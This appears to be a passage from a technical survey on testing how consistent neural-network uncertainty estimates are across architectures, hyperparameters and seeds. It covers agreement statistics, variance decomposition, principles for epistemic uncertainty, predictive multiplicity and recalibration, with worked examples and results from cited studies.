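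The next step is to list the settings. *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations* (2024) recommends looking at "all reasonable combinations of reasonable choices". For a sensitivity test, a reasonable choice is one that a competent engineer could have made before seeing any uncertainty estimates, such as two or four hidden layers, ReLU or SiLU, and a weight decay within the usual range. The developer should write the list down before training anything, because narrowing the ranges afterwards can easily make a method look stable.

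Some of these settings will predict too badly for anyone to deploy, so a setting should stay in the test only if its average validation error is within a stated tolerance of the best setting's. The tolerance has to allow for noise in the validation score. An accuracy of 90% on 1,000 validation examples has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a tolerance of 0.2 points would mostly select settings that scored well by chance.

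Filtering on prediction error alone will accept some models with bad uncertainty estimates. For example, Jordahn and colleagues' collapsed variance heads would pass, although anyone who checked their NLL would reject them. If the developers of the real system would check NLL, the test should apply a tolerance to it too. Reporting the results with and without the NLL filter is useful because the difference shows how much of the inconsistency an ordinary check would have caught.

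One training run per setting isn't enough to decide which settings to keep. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, trained four kinds of model 50 times at each of nine training-set sizes, drawing a new training sample each time. They scored each run with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the observed outcome. For networks with a variance head, scores varied much more between runs at certain intermediate sizes. In the worst case, a single run came within 10% of the 50-run average only 5.9% of the time. β-NLL reduced the problem substantially, and MC dropout rarely had it. The variation would be smaller with a fixed training set, but variance heads will probably still need more repetitions than other estimators.

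### Crossing the factors

The test should include a model trained with each combination of the chosen settings. Suppose Ana's spread is 4 points at the default settings, 4 with a wider network and 4 with weaker weight decay, but 12 with both changes. Changing one setting at a time would suggest that neither matters. Koermer and Klein found many such interactions. The analysis has to allow for them too. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) warns that regressing the result on each choice, a common method, assumes the choices have independent, additive effects.

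Two depths, two widths, three activation functions and two weight decays make 24 combinations, or cells. Each cell needs several repetitions with different seeds. If the estimator is an ensemble, one repetition is a complete ensemble with new seeds for all its members, so five repetitions of a five-member ensemble take 25 networks per cell and 600 in all. If that takes too much computation, a random selection of the cells is better than sweeping one setting at a time, because it still varies all the settings together.

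The developer should save every network's prediction for every test input, and the predicted variance if there is one. For 600 networks and 10,000 inputs, that is 12 million numbers, or about 48 megabytes. With these, anyone can later switch from standard deviation to mutual information, or see what ten-member ensembles would have given, without retraining. (Regrouping the same 25 networks into many different ensembles can smooth the results, but it doesn't create new independent repetitions.)

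To decide which factors to average over and which to report separately, Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, suggest averaging over a factor only if the reported result doesn't name its level and any level could stand in for another. Seeds meet this condition, while depth and activation function usually don't. In their example, the language model Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B on a set of science questions by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but lost by 16.6 points when it contained two. Averaged over both prompts, Qwen2-1.5B is 6.4 points ahead, which hides the change of winner. An average over activation functions could similarly hide that Ana's estimate is high with ReLU and low with tanh.

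### The noise floor

Two ensembles from identical pipelines will give different spreads, because each estimates a standard deviation from only a few networks. If the members' predictions for an input are roughly Gaussian, the relative standard error of the spread from $M$ members is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(M-1)}}.$$

| Members | Relative standard error | Typical difference between two identical pipelines |
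|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 40% |
| 10 | 24% | 27% |
| 20 | 16% | 18% |
| 51 | 10% | 11% |

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) give this formula for networks that replace engineering simulations, but they caution that trained networks may not behave like independent Gaussian draws. The repetitions in each cell measure the actual noise, so the formula is mainly useful for planning.

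Averaging over thousands of test inputs doesn't remove all of this noise, because the same five networks produce every spread in the test set. If they happen to be unusually similar, the spreads will be too low almost everywhere. Comparing ensembles of different sizes can also introduce a small bias. The common formula for the spread divides by $M$, which makes the spread of five members about 6% smaller than that of ten, even if the networks come from the same pipeline. Dividing by $M-1$ removes most of the difference.

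Before training anything, the developer can work out how small a difference the test could detect. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, define a minimum detectable difference as one that a new experiment would find in the right direction 80% of the time. If two settings give results with standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ between repetitions, and their averages are already well known, it is

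$$0.84\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}.$$

In their data, models trained on 50 synthetic examples had an average CRPS of 0.192 with MC dropout and 0.206 with ensembles, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.017. After 50 repetitions, it was practically certain that dropout was better on average. But the gap of 0.014 is smaller than the minimum detectable difference of 0.019, and by the same calculation, dropout would score better in only about 73% of comparisons between one new run of each method.

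The formula also applies to Ana's spread. For five Gaussian members, the natural logarithm of the spread has a standard deviation of about 0.40 between repetitions. With one ensemble per setting, the minimum detectable difference is $0.84\times0.40\sqrt2\approx0.48$, so one setting would have to give a spread about 1.6 times as large as the other for her to detect the difference. Averaging five ensembles per setting reduces the factor to about 1.24.

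### What noise does to a correlation

Noise also lowers the correlation between two pipelines' estimates. Li and Ni define the reliability of a score as the share of the differences between inputs that would reappear after retraining with a new seed. If the true scores have variance $\tau^2$ across inputs and the seed adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the reliability is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2},$$

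which is also the correlation to expect between two identical pipelines. For the logarithm of a five-member spread, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.16. If most inputs have similar spreads, so that $\tau=0.5$, two identical pipelines will correlate at only $0.25/0.41\approx0.61$. If the spreads range over orders of magnitude, so that $\tau=2$, they will correlate at 0.96. A correlation of 0.6 between two depths may therefore mean that depth hardly matters or that it matters a great deal, depending on the dataset.

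Li and Ni measured the reliability of two scores for how difficult each of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images is. Dynamic uncertainty, which measures how much the probability of the correct class fluctuates during training, had a reliability of 0.84 for a single seed. EL2N, which measures the size of the prediction error early in training, had a reliability of 0.58.

The textbook correction for noise divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two settings correlate at 0.60 and each has a reliability of 0.61, the corrected correlation is 0.98, so almost all of the disagreement was noise. If each has a reliability of 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.75, so part of the disagreement is a real difference between the settings.

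The correction is risky when the reliabilities are low or poorly estimated. When Li and Ni applied it separately to each class of about 500 images, with two seeds, 70 of the 100 classes got impossible correlations, with absolute values above 1 and as large as about 24,000. They recommend correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. This raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88 when applied to all the images, with different seeds for the two scores. A simpler option is to report the average correlation between repetitions of the same setting alongside the average correlation between different settings.

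### Agreement statistics and what each one misses

The simplest statistic is the standard deviation of one observation's estimates across settings, after averaging over the seeds in each cell. On the raw scale it has the units of the outcome, so it is easy to interpret, but observations with large estimates dominate any summary. A pipeline that understates all its uncertainties will also look stable on this scale. On a logarithmic scale, a change from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as one from 10 to 20. This suits estimates that cover a wide range, but it can make a negligible change look serious. The median and the 95th percentile across observations describe the typical case better than the maximum that FairlyUncertain reports.

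Saran and colleagues give an example in which only a logarithmic scale is practical. They trained networks to predict which protein binds to a DNA sequence, then applied MC dropout to the same trained networks in different ways. With a dropout rate of 0.25 in the last layer only, accuracy was 95.0% and the median standard deviation was 0.000018. With a rate of 0.5 in all layers, accuracy was 94.4% and the median standard deviation was 0.16, almost 9,000 times as large. However, the last-layer setting gave 9.6% of the test sequences a standard deviation of exactly zero, which has no logarithm, so anyone using a log scale has to report how they treated such cases.

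Rank correlations ignore the scale altogether. Spearman's correlation uses the difference $d_i$ between each observation's ranks under the two pipelines. For $n$ observations without ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Kendall's tau compares pairs of observations. If the two pipelines put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

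A Kendall's tau of 0.5 means that the pipelines rank 75% of pairs in the same order. Spearman's correlation is more sensitive than tau to a few large changes in rank. If one of five students goes from most to least uncertain and the others keep their order, Spearman's correlation is 0 and tau is 0.2. If instead two separate pairs of neighbours each swap places, Spearman's correlation is 0.8 and tau is 0.6. Both measures give the middle of the ranking as much weight as the top, but a developer who sends the most uncertain 2% of cases for review cares only about the top.

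To deal with that problem, one can count the observations that both pipelines rank among their $k$ most uncertain. This count needs to be compared with chance, because two unrelated rankings of $n$ observations share $k^2/n$ of their top $k$ on average. With $k=100$, that is 17 in a pool of 574 observations and 53 in a pool of 190, so an overlap of 70 is much stronger evidence of agreement in the larger pool. The count also doesn't distinguish an observation that falls from 100th to 101st place from one that falls to the bottom.

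The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic compares the two distributions of estimates. It is the largest gap between

$$F_A(t)\quad\text{and}\quad F_B(t),$$

the shares of observations with an estimate of at most $t$ under each pipeline. It doesn't register which observation has which estimate. In the example of Ana and Ben, each pipeline gives half of the students a variance of 36 and the other half 100, so the KS statistic is 0. The rank correlation between the pipelines is also 0, because knowing one pipeline's estimate for a student tells us nothing about the other's. The p-value of the KS test is even less useful here. It assumes two independent samples, whereas both pipelines score the same observations, and with a large enough test set even a trivial shift is significant.

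The share of flipped decisions is the fraction of observations for which one pipeline abstains and the other answers. It is the measure closest to what users experience, but it depends on how many estimates lie near the threshold, and it can be small just because abstention is rare. For example, if two unrelated scores each abstain on 10% of cases, only 18% of decisions flip. The test should therefore report flips between repetitions of one setting alongside flips between settings, preferably at more than one threshold.

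### How much of the variation comes from the setting?

Suppose Ana has these uncertainty estimates from three repetitions at each of two depths:

| Depth | Estimates | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.0004 |
| 6 | 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.0001 |

The average variance within a cell is $(0.0004+0.0001)/2=0.00025$. The variance of the two means is 0.00605. Part of that comes from seed noise, since each mean averages only three estimates, so the component due to depth is

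$$0.00605-\frac{0.00025}{3}\approx0.0060.$$

Depth therefore accounts for $0.0060/(0.0060+0.00025)\approx96\%$ of the variation in Ana's estimate. This figure applies to these two depths and gives little information about depths of 3 or 20.

The seed noise in this example is unusually small, at about 9% of the estimate. Ensembles would need about 60 members to be that stable. With five-member ensembles and the same halving of Ana's true spread, the expected share for depth on the log scale would be only about 60%. The same effect could therefore produce a share of 60% for one setting and 96% for another because the amount of noise differed. Reporting the size of each component as well as its share avoids this confusion.

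Two other students are now added, with estimates averaged over the repetitions:

| Student | Depth 2 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Ben | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Cleo | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Increasing the depth from 2 to 6 halved every estimate but left the ranking unchanged, so Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau are both 1. Whether the halving matters depends on how the developer uses the estimates. If the system abstains when an estimate exceeds 0.18, it abstains on all three students at depth 2 but only on Cleo at depth 6, so two of the three decisions change. If it instead sends the most uncertain third of students for review, it selects Cleo at both depths.

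A full variance analysis separates these two kinds of change. Let $u_{ics}$ be the logarithm of the estimate for observation $i$ under setting $c$ in repetition $s$:

$$u_{ics}=\mu+a_i+b_c+d_{ic}+g_{cs}+e_{ics}.$$

Here $a_i$ is how uncertain the observation is in general, $b_c$ is how much the setting raises or lowers all estimates together, and $d_{ic}$ is how much the setting changes this observation relative to the others. A shift shared by all estimates from one repetition is $g_{cs}$, and $e_{ics}$ is the remaining noise. For the three students, the effect of depth is entirely in $b_c$. If Ben's estimate had doubled while Ana's halved, the average effect on them would be zero and all of the change would be in $d_{ic}$.

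Recalibration can remove $b_c$ but not $d_{ic}$. Tangsali and colleagues recalibrated their ensemble by multiplying its standard deviations by factors between 2.6 and 3.4, which they fitted on separate data. If the real system will include a step like this, the test should include it for each version, and the report should compare the versions both before and after recalibration.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies a similar decomposition to 34 benchmark metrics, dividing the variation among model variants, training seeds and snapshots from a single training run. It also shows that rank correlations are unreliable when few items are ranked. With four variants and three seeds, random rankings give a negative average correlation between seeds about 55% of the time. A developer who ranked four architectures by their average spread would have the same problem, but correlations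 across thousands of observations avoid it.

### Agreement measured so far

Saran and colleagues compared an ensemble of ten networks, a variational Bayesian network and MC dropout on the same test inputs. They trained all three to similar accuracy and repeated the comparison with five seeds, each with its own split of the data. On DNA and RNA sequences with one label each, the median Kendall's tau between the methods' uncertainty rankings was between 0.51 and 0.78, which means the methods ranked about 76% to 89% of sequence pairs in the same order. On the RNA data, including sequences with several labels, the methods shared between 69 and 88 of their 100 most uncertain sequences, on average across classes.

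Agreement was much worse when the task was to recognise cell types from gene activity. On balanced data, MC dropout had a tau of 0.12 with the Bayesian network and −0.12 with the ensemble, although all three were about 99% accurate. The Bayesian network and the ensemble correlated positively, but for the rarest cell type, their lists of the 100 most uncertain cells had no cells in common in three of the five seeds. A correlation over all cells would not have revealed this.

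Saran and colleagues used the KS test differently, to compare each method with itself before and after a change to the training data. When they made the RNA classes unequal in size, the ensemble's estimates shifted the most by this measure. But the ensemble became more confident about every class, including the one that was now relatively rare, whereas the other two methods became less confident when they predicted that class. The KS statistic has no sign, so anyone relying on it would have judged the ensemble the most responsive.

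They also checked how many ensemble members it takes to get a stable ranking. On the RNA data, the ranking from five members had an average tau of 0.90 with the ranking from all ten. This overstates how well separate ensembles would agree, because the five are part of the ten. If the spreads vary log-normally across inputs and the members are Gaussian, a tau of 0.90 between half an ensemble and the whole corresponds to about 0.82 between two separate five-member ensembles. Agreement is still high, despite an error of about 35% in each five-member spread, because the spreads on this task ranged over several orders of magnitude.

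Tangsali and colleagues directly measured how well uncertainty rankings agree after retraining. Their networks predicted the air pressure and friction on a car's surface, from which they calculated its drag. They trained two kinds of model three times each, changing only the seed, and ranked 100 cars of each body style by the uncertainty of the predicted drag. The Spearman correlation between training runs was 0.94 to 0.98 for a Gaussian process on top of a neural network, and 0.89 to 0.99 for MC dropout. They didn't retrain their ensemble.

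These correlations are probably higher than they would be for a single point on a car's surface, because the drag uncertainty adds up variances from the whole surface, which averages out some of the noise. The correlations also describe only the noise floor, because the architecture and hyperparameters never changed.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 uncertainty estimators on four datasets and three older open language models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. It ranked the estimators by how well they detected hallucinations (statements without support in the given text or in what the model should know). The average Kendall's tau was only 0.09 to 0.13 between rankings from different datasets, compared with 0.30 to 0.71, depending on the dataset, between rankings from different language models.

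Those taus describe the ranking of estimators, so they can't show whether two models are uncertain about the same questions. Agnimo and colleagues compared estimators on the same responses. Three of the best, all based on the probability that the model gave to its own answer, had Spearman correlations of at least 0.78 with one another. Because they share that input, their agreement is less surprising than agreement between separately trained networks would be. Estimators can also agree because they track something other than uncertainty, such as the length of the answer, which had a correlation of 0.61 with a score based on the model's attention.

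| Source | What changed | What was ranked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saran and colleagues, DNA and RNA | Estimation method | Sequences | Kendall 0.51 to 0.78 |
| Saran and colleagues, balanced cell types | MC dropout against the other two methods | Cells | Kendall −0.12 and 0.12 |
| Saran and colleagues, RNA | Five members against all ten | Sequences | Kendall 0.90 |
| Tangsali and colleagues | Seed | Cars | Spearman 0.89 to 0.99 |
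| Agnimo and colleagues | Estimator, among three related ones | Responses | Spearman at least 0.78 |
| Agnimo and colleagues | Language model | Estimators | Kendall 0.30 to 0.71 |
| Agnimo and colleagues | Dataset | Estimators | Kendall 0.09 to 0.13 |

None of these experiments crossed architectures and hyperparameters and then compared the estimates for each observation with a seed-only baseline. Saran and colleagues come closest with their dropout settings, but they report only the effect on the size of the estimates, not on the ranking of individual sequences.

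### A reporting checklist

A report on a sensitivity test should state:

- the training, validation and test data, and whether the test was repeated on other training samples
- every setting tried, the tolerance, and which settings it excluded
- the number of repetitions per cell and of members per ensemble
- how the estimate was computed, including any recalibration and the treatment of zeros
- the spread of each observation's estimates across settings, on raw and log scales
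- rank correlation, top-$k$ overlap and flipped decisions, each between settings and between seeds alone
- the variance components, separating shifts in all estimates from changes to individual ones
- where to download the individual predictions

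## Should different pipelines agree at all, and which estimate is right when they do not?

A sensitivity test can show that an extra layer doubles Ana's uncertainty estimate, but not whether the change is a fault. Under Rosenblatt and Witter's consistency axiom, the change is a fault. The argument for this view is that Ana's exam scores would vary by the same amount whichever network the developer had chosen.

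Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, instead hold that epistemic uncertainty is a property of a model and its training data together, so a different network should usually have a different amount of it. On this view, a change in epistemic uncertainty between networks is an error only if it is in the wrong direction.

### Two principles for epistemic uncertainty

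Fellaji and colleagues propose two rules for the right direction. Their data-related principle says that adding training examples should never increase epistemic uncertainty. Their model-related principle says that a model should have at least as much of it as any of its submodels. (Freezing some of a model's weights at constant values gives a submodel.) With $U_{D,M}(x)$ for the uncertainty of model $M$ at input $x$ after training on data $D$,

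$$D_1\subseteq D_2\ \Rightarrow\ U_{D_1,M}(x)\ge U_{D_2,M}(x),\qquad M_1\preceq M_2\ \Rightarrow\ U_{D,M_1}(x)\le U_{D,M_2}(x).$$

The argument for the data-related principle comes from active learning, where a system may skip a label because its uncertainty about that input is below a threshold. If more data could raise the uncertainty above the threshold, the system would later request a label it had skipped when it had less data. The model-related principle reflects overfitting, since a more flexible model can fit the same data in more ways.

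Both principles hold in Bayesian linear regression. With $k$ uncorrelated features, $n$ examples, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior variance $\sigma_0^2$ for each coefficient, the epistemic variance, averaged over inputs, is

$$\frac{k}{1/\sigma_0^2+n/\sigma^2}.$$

If the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 4 and there are 100 examples, the variance is 0.38 with 10 features and 0.77 with 20. With 400 examples, the variance for 20 features falls to 0.20.

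For mutual information, Fellaji and colleagues prove that the data-related principle holds on average. Let $Y$ be the outcome at a test input, $Y'$ a new training outcome and $\Theta$ the weights. The expected fall in mutual information is

$$I(Y;Y')-I(Y;Y'\mid\Theta)=I(Y;Y')\ge 0.$$

The second term disappears because, once the weights are known, one outcome gives no information about another.

A single observation can still raise the uncertainty. Suppose a machine prints "yes" either 90% or 10% of the time, and a model assigns a probability of 95% to the 90% rate. The mutual information is 0.080 nats. A "yes" would reduce it to 0.010, and a "no" would increase it to 0.327. Under the model, "yes" has a probability of 86%, so the average mutual information after one observation is 0.054, lower than before. But if the machine really prints "no" 90% of the time, the average rises to 0.295.

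The theorem averages over the outcomes the model predicts, which may differ from those that occur. In interpreting their experiments, Fellaji and colleagues argue that violations in trained networks can only come from a poor approximation to the exact posterior, because the theorem holds for that posterior. But the machine example has an exact posterior and still violates the principle, because its prior favours the wrong answer.

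The model-related principle has less support. All of a model's weights carry at least as much information about the outcome as some of them do, but this inequality compares the full model with an average over many submodels. As Fellaji and colleagues acknowledge, a developer wants to compare the full model with one particular submodel. Their definition of a submodel also requires the shared weights to have the same prior in both models. Developers usually give wider layers smaller starting weights to keep the outputs at the same scale, so if the starting weights count as the prior, a narrow network isn't strictly a submodel of a wide one.

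### The conflictual loss

Fellaji and colleagues tested ensembles of ten networks, each with two hidden layers, ranging from 128 and 64 units to 2,048 and 1,024. They trained them on between 0.5% and 100% of the available data. They then counted how often average mutual information fell, as the two principles predict, when they moved to the next larger dataset or the next smaller network. In standard ensembles, it usually fell when the dataset grew, except on CIFAR-10, but almost never when the network got smaller. The latter result is consistent with the falling spread of wide networks.

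To correct this, they designed the conflictual loss, which gives each ensemble member a class $c$ of its own to favour:

$$L_c=-\sum_{(x,y)}\big[\log P(y\mid x)+\lambda\log P(c\mid x)\big].$$

With $\lambda=0.05$, this is like adding one fake example of class $c$ for every 20 real examples. Where the data provide little information, the members' biases toward different classes make their predictions diverge. The table gives averages over all network and dataset sizes, first for the standard ensemble and then for the conflictual one.

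| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that follow the data-related principle | 100% → 100% | 88% → 97% | 42% → 98% |
| Steps that follow the model-related principle | 0% → 96% | 17% → 98% | 15% → 100% |
| Mutual information | 0.014 → 0.245 | 0.079 → 0.427 | 0.102 → 0.507 |
| Accuracy | 93.5% → 93.9% | 69.0% → 69.3% | 61.6% → 61.8% |
| AUROC for unfamiliar images | 0.883 → 0.862 | 0.772 → 0.782 | 0.691 → 0.742 |
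| AUROC for the model's own errors | 0.934 → 0.932 | 0.826 → 0.782 | 0.748 → 0.741 |

The new loss restored both principles without reducing accuracy. Fellaji and colleagues had designed it only for the data-related principle and can't fully explain why it also restored the other. The loss improved detection of unfamiliar images on two of the three datasets but made errors harder to detect on all three.

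Some of the added disagreement would remain however much data the networks had, because the number of fake examples grows with the number of real ones. With ten classes, no label noise and members that minimise the loss perfectly, the member that favours the right class gives it a probability of 1. Each of the other nine gives the right class 0.952 and the class it favours 0.048. The mutual information is then about 0.10 nats, well above the standard ensemble's average of 0.014 on MNIST. A smaller $\lambda$ would reduce this remaining disagreement, but neither principle determines which $\lambda$ is right.

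A useless score can also satisfy both principles. For example, the number of weights divided by the number of training examples always moves in the right direction, but it is the same for every input. It satisfies the principles for much the same reason that a constant satisfies the consistency axiom.

An uncertainty score can also still be useful when it moves in the wrong direction. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with between 4 and 41 million parameters, leaving out three classes to serve as unfamiliar images. The larger networks had lower aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, yet they were more accurate and better at detecting unfamiliar images.

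### Which kind of uncertainty should stay the same?

The two positions mostly concern different quantities. One is how much scores vary among students with the same recorded data. That depends on the students, so an estimate of it shouldn't change with the number of layers. The other is how many settings of the weights are plausible after training, which depends partly on the network and can change when layers are added.

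A score that adds the noise variance and the disagreement term can't be judged by either rule. Suppose Ana's true noise variance is 64. A small network estimates it correctly and adds a disagreement term of 4, for a total of 68. If a larger network also estimates the noise variance correctly but has a disagreement term of 16, the total is 80. The score then fails the consistency test, although both parts behave as they should. If the larger network instead estimates the noise variance as 52, the total stays at 68 and the score passes, although the noise estimate is wrong.

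Separating noise from epistemic uncertainty is harder in practice, because a network's noise estimate can include its own prediction errors. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) shows this for a deep ensemble on synthetic data with almost no noise. The members shared a systematic error in the mean, so the ensemble overestimated the noise and underestimated the epistemic uncertainty.

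Researchers disagree about whether this is a mistake. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes two schools of thought about a straight line fitted to a quadratic curve. One school calls the leftover error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while the other says it isn't aleatoric because a better type of model could remove it. The consistency axiom makes sense for noise only under the second definition, since under the first the noise changes with the architecture. The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the inputs. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* notes that adding features generally lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty, because the richer model needs more data.

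Epistemic uncertainty has rival definitions as well. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, define it as reducible loss, meaning how far a model's loss exceeds the lowest loss that any model could reach. Larger language models have less of it. With $\bar L$ for the members' average loss, $L_{\text{ens}}$ for the ensemble's loss and $E$ for the lowest possible loss,

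$$\underbrace{\bar L-E}_{\text{reducible loss}}=\underbrace{\bar L-L_{\text{ens}}}_{\text{visible as disagreement}}+\underbrace{L_{\text{ens}}-E}_{\text{invisible}}.$$

The part of the error that disagreement does not capture includes errors that all the members share. In one family of models, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces this part by 42% and disagreement by 31%. Disagreement therefore shrinks but accounts for a growing share of the models' error. The size of that share is uncertain because $E$ has to be estimated.

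This contradicts Fellaji and colleagues less directly than it seems to. A larger network can have more ways to fit the data and still be closer to the truth, and the model-related principle describes only the first of these. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried rewarding disagreement between members. The spread rose at every model size, but the members got worse, which cancelled most of the extra benefit from averaging. They call the reward pointless. Fellaji and colleagues' small classifiers had no such loss of accuracy.

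More data doesn't always help either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) distinguishes ignorance that more data of the same kind would remove from ignorance that requires a different kind of data, and argues that the usual estimators miss the second kind. For example, if every student in the records with a long commute also has an evening job, no number of similar records can separate the two effects, but it could be possible with records from a school where some students have only one of the two.

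The right test therefore depends on what the estimate is for:

| Purpose of the estimate | Should it change with the pipeline? | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the outcome, given the inputs | No | Repeated outcomes for similar cases |
| Ignorance about a given model's weights | Yes, with the model and the prior | Accurate posterior sampling on a small problem |
| Distance from the best possible prediction | Yes, it should fall as the model improves | Test loss, if the noise is known |
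| Arbitrariness of a decision | Only with the set of acceptable models | Retraining |

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* suggests starting from the decision that the estimate will inform and deriving the uncertainty measure from the loss that a wrong decision would cause.

### Disagreement as information about a person

The last row of the table comes from research on multiplicity, which studies how much acceptable models differ. Here disagreement shows that a person's result depends on which acceptable model the developer happened to choose. It is not a defect in the estimate or a measure of ignorance about the weights.

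Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, surveyed 80 papers in this field. Its central concept is the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform about equally well by chosen criteria. Ganesh and colleagues say that uncertainty averages over all models in proportion to their probability given the data, while multiplicity considers only the Rashomon set $R$. They give two formulas for multiplicity:

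$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta\in R}\,p_\theta(x)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \operatorname{Var}_{\theta\in R}\big[f_\theta(x)\big].$$

The first is the total entropy from the usual split, so it also includes noise in the outcome. Only the variance isolates disagreement.

Ganesh and colleagues recommend measuring uncertainty when choosing which labels to collect, and multiplicity when studying how a developer's choices affect people. They also explain why agreement between models isn't always desirable. Someone rejected by one employer can apply to another, but if all employers use models that make the same mistakes, that person may be rejected everywhere. A patient or a defendant usually gets only one decision, so arbitrariness does more harm in those cases.

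Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured multiplicity in medical imaging with 1,500 networks. They trained 50 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, varying only the starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which at least one network disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2% for a blood cell dataset to 50% for breast ultrasound.

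They then compared a 5.3-million-parameter network with a 19.5-million-parameter version. An image is stable here if all 50 networks give it the same diagnosis.

| Dataset | Accuracy, small → large | Change in share of stable images | Images that became stable or unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% → 99.1% | −0.6 points | 1.9% |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% → 95.9% | −0.6 points | 5.4% |
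| Retinal scans | 86.7% → 91.1% | +9.9 points | 14.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 83.0% → 82.8% | +0.1 points | 5.2% |
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% → 89.1% | +12.8 points | 30.8% |

Stability improved substantially only where accuracy did. Lockfisch and colleagues cite an earlier result that helps explain this. When an ensemble is well calibrated, two of its members disagree about as often as a single member is wrong. Lower disagreement in a larger network is an improvement for a patient, though Fellaji and colleagues would count it as an error.

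The average also hides changes for individual patients. On chest X-rays, the share of stable images barely changed, but 5.2% of images switched between stable and unstable. Some of these switches are probably noise, since an image becomes unstable if even one of the 50 networks disagrees. A second set of 50 small networks would show how many switches happen without any change in capacity.

Lockfisch and colleagues also built ensembles of two, five and ten networks that give a diagnosis only when all members agree and otherwise leave the patient to a doctor. In most cases, two such ensembles agreed with each other more often than two single networks did, and their diagnoses were more accurate. The exceptions were on breast ultrasound, where the test set has only 156 images, and on blood cells, where agreement was already above 99%. Abstaining didn't help with mistakes that all members shared,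 which were common on chest X-rays.

Whether two models count as equally good depends on the statistical test. Lockfisch and colleagues compared overall accuracies and found that nearly all their networks were indistinguishable from the best one. A test that compares the networks image by image was much stricter. For one architecture on abdominal CT, only 12% of the other networks were indistinguishable from the best on the test set.

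Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues propose a legal use for multiplicity in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026). Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation that covers accuracy "for specific persons", and Article 13 requires similar information to be given to the organisations that use the system, where appropriate. The Act doesn't explain how to choose or assess those persons, and the technical standards were unfinished when the paper appeared.

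Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest that providers supply a tool that computes a conflict ratio for each new person. If $n_0$ models in the Rashomon set predict "no" and $n_1$ predict "yes", the ratio is

$$\frac{\min(n_0,n_1)}{n_0+n_1}.$$

An 80–20 vote gives a ratio of 0.2, and the maximum is 0.5. An organisation using the system would refer people with a high ratio to a human. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the organisation's current duties under the Act.

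A provider has to vary the training data as well as the model settings to find enough of the conflicts. In a test with synthetic data, half of the points lay in a region where both labels were equally likely. Decision trees trained on the same 8,000 points largely agreed even there, while trees trained on fresh samples split roughly evenly. Resampling the original points worked almost as well, with only 200 trees. On COMPAS, 500 retrained trees disagreed on 48% of people, and an exhaustive set of more than two million trees disagreed on 52%.

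However, the conflict ratio is a poor measure of accuracy for one person because, like other vote counts, it ignores noise in the outcome. It also depends on the model class and on how much worse than the best model the others are allowed to be. In an experiment on US employment data, the best tree was 77.6% accurate and the 10-point tolerance admitted trees that were only 68% accurate, so some of the conflict may come from models that no careful developer would deploy.

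### What recalibration can settle

When two pipelines give Ana different estimates, recalibrating both on held-out outcomes may not make them agree. The usual methods apply one increasing function to all of a pipeline's estimates, which can correct their scale but not their ranking. Two pipelines that rank Ana and Ben in opposite orders, like those in the example with commutes and evening jobs, will still do so after recalibration.

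A separate correction for each group of students could reverse the order, given enough measured outcomes from each group. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a related method that finds regions where two models' predictions differ substantially and moves those predictions closer together.

Even the correction to the scale may not transfer between systems or architectures. Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, trained ensembles of eight networks to predict the forces on atoms. The multiple of the ensemble spread that exceeded 90% of the actual errors was 14 for an aluminium surface, 7.7 for liquid water and 1.4 for benzene. With Gaussian errors and correct standard deviations it would be 1.64, so by this measure the spread was about 8.5 times too small for aluminium, 4.7 times too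 small for water and slightly too large for benzene. Kahle and Zipoli conclude that developers have to calibrate ensembles for each system and architecture. Their results can't separate the effect of the system from that of the architecture, because the benzene networks also had a different architecture.

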